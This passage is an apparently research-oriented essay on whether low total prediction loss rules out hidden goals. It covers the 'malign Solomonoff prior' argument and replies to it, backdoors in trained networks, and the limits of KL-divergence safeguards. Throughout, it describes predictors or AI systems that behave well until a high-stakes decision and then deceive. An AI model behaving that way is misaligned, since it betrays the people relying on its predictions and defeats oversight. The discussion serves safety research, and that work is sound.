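The probability of less exotic cues is also hard to estimate. In another of the critique's examples, a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The right figure depends on what people write, so studying the model alone may not settle it. ARC holds that an estimate only needs to reflect as much about such correlations as the model itself has learned. According to the critique, this is reasonable but probably of little use for predicting accidental misbehaviour, since a model may have learned nothing about how often people will set it off. Predicting deliberate deception would require extracting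 the model's own estimate of how likely its cue is to appear, and according to the critique, it is unclear how analysing a whole distribution of inputs would help.

ARC acknowledged in its original post that its methods hadn't beaten importance sampling in experiments, and Hilton said in an October 2025 talk that sampling-based methods still did better on language models. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC has since matched the accuracy of ordinary random sampling on networks with random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. Trained networks are much harder, and ARC says in *AlgZoo* that merely matching random sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough.

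## How many confident errors a bounded total loss allows

One can add up the loss over predictions instead of averaging it. For some predictors, the total stays below a fixed limit no matter how many predictions they make, which sounds like a much stronger guarantee than a low average.

The best-known case is a Bayesian mixture, which works like the hedge over whole continuations but combines a longer list of predictors, called hypotheses, each with its own prior weight. Suppose the list includes the process μ that really generates the data, with prior weight w. The hedge inequality then limits the extra loss of the mixture ξ:

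ln( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w) for every sequence x.

*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* averages this over sequences drawn from μ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of the expected KL divergences at each prediction, so that sum is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. If the true process isn't on the list, the inequality still holds relative to any hypothesis on the list.

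Solomonoff induction uses all possible computer programs as its hypotheses. A program of n bits gets a weight of about 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the total excess loss is at most about K·ln 2 nats. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), such bounds hold for every process that a computer could simulate. No real computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

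Take a process whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Then w = 2^−1000, and the total excess loss is at most 693 nats. Over a trillion predictions, that averages at most 0.0000000007 nats per prediction, but the total still allows quite a few serious errors. The limits below assume that the true outcome was practically certain, so all of the loss on it is excess.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Loss per error (nats) | Errors that fit into 693 nats |
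|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 301 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 50 |

For a random process, the limit applies to the expected number of such errors. The same total also limits cumulative squared error, the main measure in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). But squared error is almost the same for a probability of 0.001 as for one of 0.000001, so log loss gives a tighter limit on confident errors.

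### When the errors can happen

The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so all 100 could come after a trillion perfect predictions. This can happen with a mixture of the true process and 100 rivals. All of them predict the first trillion outcomes perfectly, but each rival is wrong at a different one of 100 later moments. The rival that is wrong at the first of these moments has 99.9% of the prior weight, the next has 99.9% of what remains, and so on, which leaves the true process with 0.001^100, or about 2^−997.

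During the first trillion predictions the hypotheses all agree, so their weights don't change. At the first critical moment, a hypothesis that predicts wrongly has 99.9% of the weight. The outcome eliminates it, but the next wrong hypothesis now has 99.9% of the weight and also predicts wrongly. It takes 100 of these confident errors to eliminate every hypothesis except the true process.

Those weights are contrived, but the mechanism is general. As long as a rival makes the same predictions as the true process, the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, so even a trillion correct predictions are no evidence for one over the other. In Solomonoff induction, the starting ratio depends on program length. If the rival's program is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight, and when the two disagree, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.001. If the rival's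 program is 10 bits longer, the mixture gives the false outcome a probability of about 0.001 instead.

The simplest saboteur, which is the true program with an added instruction to err at one particular step out of a trillion, is therefore harmless. Specifying an arbitrary step takes about 40 bits, so this program has about a trillionth of the true program's weight. All trillion such programs together have about as much weight as the true one, and they add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss. To be dangerous, a program would have to err at an important moment without needing a long description of when that is.

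### Programs that contain someone who waits

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some short programs would do this. Mark Xu works through the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there. Its inhabitants might realise that people in other universes make decisions using Solomonoff induction, and that the program simulating their own universe is one of those consulted. If they can control the part of their universe that the program reads out, they can make it match the data that someone elsewhere is trying to predict. The program then keeps its weight until an important decision comes up, when the inhabitants output a false prediction that serves their ends.

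Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign needs no extra length for the turn, because it contains no instruction to turn. The program's inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves. This would avoid the 40 bits that the simple saboteur needs.

Xu also gives rough numbers for the argument. He guesses that Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, could produce such inhabitants from a program of about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Only the difference in length between this program and an honest one matters. The data available at an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, but an honest program also has to account for those bytes, so they don't make the length needed to produce the inhabitants negligible.

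The inhabitants have an advantage because they can ignore most of the universes they might predict. Xu estimates that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose version of the prior favours them, and about one decision in a thousand within those. Together these factors are worth 30 to 40 bits. Even a 10-byte description of the inhabitants' universe takes 80 bits, so the advantage would be too small if that description were all extra length. But the honest program also has to describe a universe, ours. The outcome therefore depends on which description is shorter, and nobody knows how to measure either.

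David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes his argument without using program lengths. In his example, humanity asks a truthful AI, the Oracle, whether humanity's president will later approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having surrendered to them. The Oracle reasons that simulating a moment like this takes little compute, so it is probably in one of millions of simulations and not in the real crisis. It infers that whoever runs the simulations probably has values closer to the aliens' and would make surrender turn out well. So it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

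The Oracle isn't lying, and its earlier predictions may all have been accurate. Its answer is bad for humanity only if the crisis is real. Matolcsi mainly blames asking for a probability at all, because a decision should also account for the stakes, which are far higher in the real crisis than in a simulation. He treats Solomonoff's weights as one way to compare real and simulated moments in an infinite universe, where one can't simply count them.

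### Whether such programs would have enough weight

Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer Christiano's argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which is about imitation learning with humans as the experts. They accept that the hypothesis about intelligent beings is coherent, but argue that it would have very little prior weight.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings have to choose whose data to imitate. In Christiano's account, the beings pick at random from worlds that are important and open to manipulation, and happen to pick ours. A competing hypothesis is that the data come directly from a random world of that kind. It makes the same predictions until the beings intervene, and Cohen and Hutter argue that it is much simpler because it leaves the beings out. The beings would also have to be willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they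 could never verify. And if their involvement were the simpler explanation, we should believe it about our own lives too.

Cole Wyeth (2025) used to reject the argument for similar reasons but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. Under its prior, the data might come from a robot's camera or from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify the camera. Wyeth imagines a universe, Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence decision-makers. They would have no interest in the inside of a star, so a program that simulates Adversaria needs no extra bits for most of that specification.

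Cohen and Hutter's competing hypothesis would get the same saving without any inhabitants if a program can define "an important decision-maker" directly in fewer bits than it takes to simulate a universe where such beings evolve. Wyeth accepts part of this. He says that if Adversaria's program had to define intelligence, it would be simpler to point directly to the real predictor. His case therefore depends on intelligence evolving from very simple laws, and fairly early, because a very late date may take many bits to specify.

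He adds that Adversaria's inhabitants would also have to care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations trying the same thing. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Matolcsi likewise doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

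### Whether the inhabitants could find the moment

Even a program with enough weight needs inhabitants who can act at the right time. Cohen (2021) argues in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* that the inhabitants couldn't know how the program turns events in their universe into output. In his example, a small program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 (about 10^38) possible output rules, and the inhabitants can't tell from inside their simulated universe which one applies.

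Christiano replied that the inhabitants could ignore the rules they can't influence and act on many of the others at once, for instance by building huge structures or running extreme physics experiments. The honest program also needs a very unlikely rule, one that reads out a single ordinary camera on Earth. He also argued that a civilisation could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would add about 7 bits. That is little compared with the length of a whole program, but a lot when a difference of 10 bits decides which prediction wins.

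The inhabitants also need to foresee what the predictor will be asked. The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that this requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. One reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency, although the malign program would have to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

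### What an error costs the program

If a program gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.001 and the true program gives it a probability close to 1, the first program's weight relative to the true program falls by a factor of about 1,000, or about 10 bits. A program that starts with a 40-bit advantage can therefore make about four such errors before it loses that advantage. Even one error may cause lasting harm if it influences an irreversible decision.

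Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that the combined weight of malign programs need not fall over time. The simulators could stop each simulation soon after intervening and use the freed computing power to start a new one from the real history, so there would always be many simulations in which no intervention had happened yet. Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify the time of the intervention, and that few times have short descriptions, since there are only about a thousand descriptions of 10 bits. As time passes without an intervention, a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. He concedes that this could take many years, during which the possibility of an intervention might still affect its predictions at important moments.

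### What the loss permits and what training produces

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether the bound rules out hidden goals. One favours a computable version of Solomonoff induction, limited to programs below a certain length and running time, and relies on its bound on total error. Another replies that a program with goals could predict well for as long as necessary and make false predictions only when they matter. The objection is correct, because the contrived mixture of 100 rivals satisfies the bound exactly and makes all its errors at the end. However, this shows only that the loss permits such a predictor.

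Whether a learning procedure would produce such a predictor depends on its inductive bias, meaning which predictors it favours among those that fit the data equally well. The only part of this bias that appears in the bound is w, the weight of the true process. For Solomonoff induction the bias is explicit, and the dispute over prior weight is about program lengths. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, initial weights and gradient descent, and nobody has a formula for the weight it gives to honest and malign predictors.

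According to Xu, Christiano makes roughly the same argument about neural networks. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, also thinks the problem is general. She thinks it requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations might run simulations.

Cohen and Hutter disagree. They consider gradient descent separately, and imagine a network in which one part predicts what a human would do. A second part, with goals of its own, passes on these predictions until it sees a chance to act. During training, a constant "yes" could do everything the second part does, so they expect training to put that part's parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the architecture. The backdoor in Llama faded during clean fine-tuning, which suggests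 that training can weaken behaviour it never exercises. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

Cohen and Hutter also make a more basic argument that an AI that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done so. Its behaviour on that occasion would be a poor imitation, but its total loss could still be low. The argument therefore also relies on the learner's bias, or on training data that cover similar situations.

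The limit of 100 errors doesn't carry over to a deployed network either. A mixture loses confidence in a hypothesis after each error, but a network with fixed weights can make the same error every time the context recurs. Further training for reward can also make a rare behaviour common. It is common practice to keep a reward-trained model's KL divergence from a purely predictive model small, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds that this isn't a reliable safeguard if the predictive model is Bayesian. This may be because always doing something that the predictive model would do once in a thousand times adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence.

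Letting an imitator ask the human demonstrator what to do can give a stronger guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability can be bounded with such an imitator in charge. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often. Asking helps because a rival hypothesis that is about to err must disagree with the true hypothesis at that moment, so an imitator that asks whenever its leading hypotheses disagree can catch the error before acting on it. An ordinary language model has no demonstrator to ask when it reaches a rare context.
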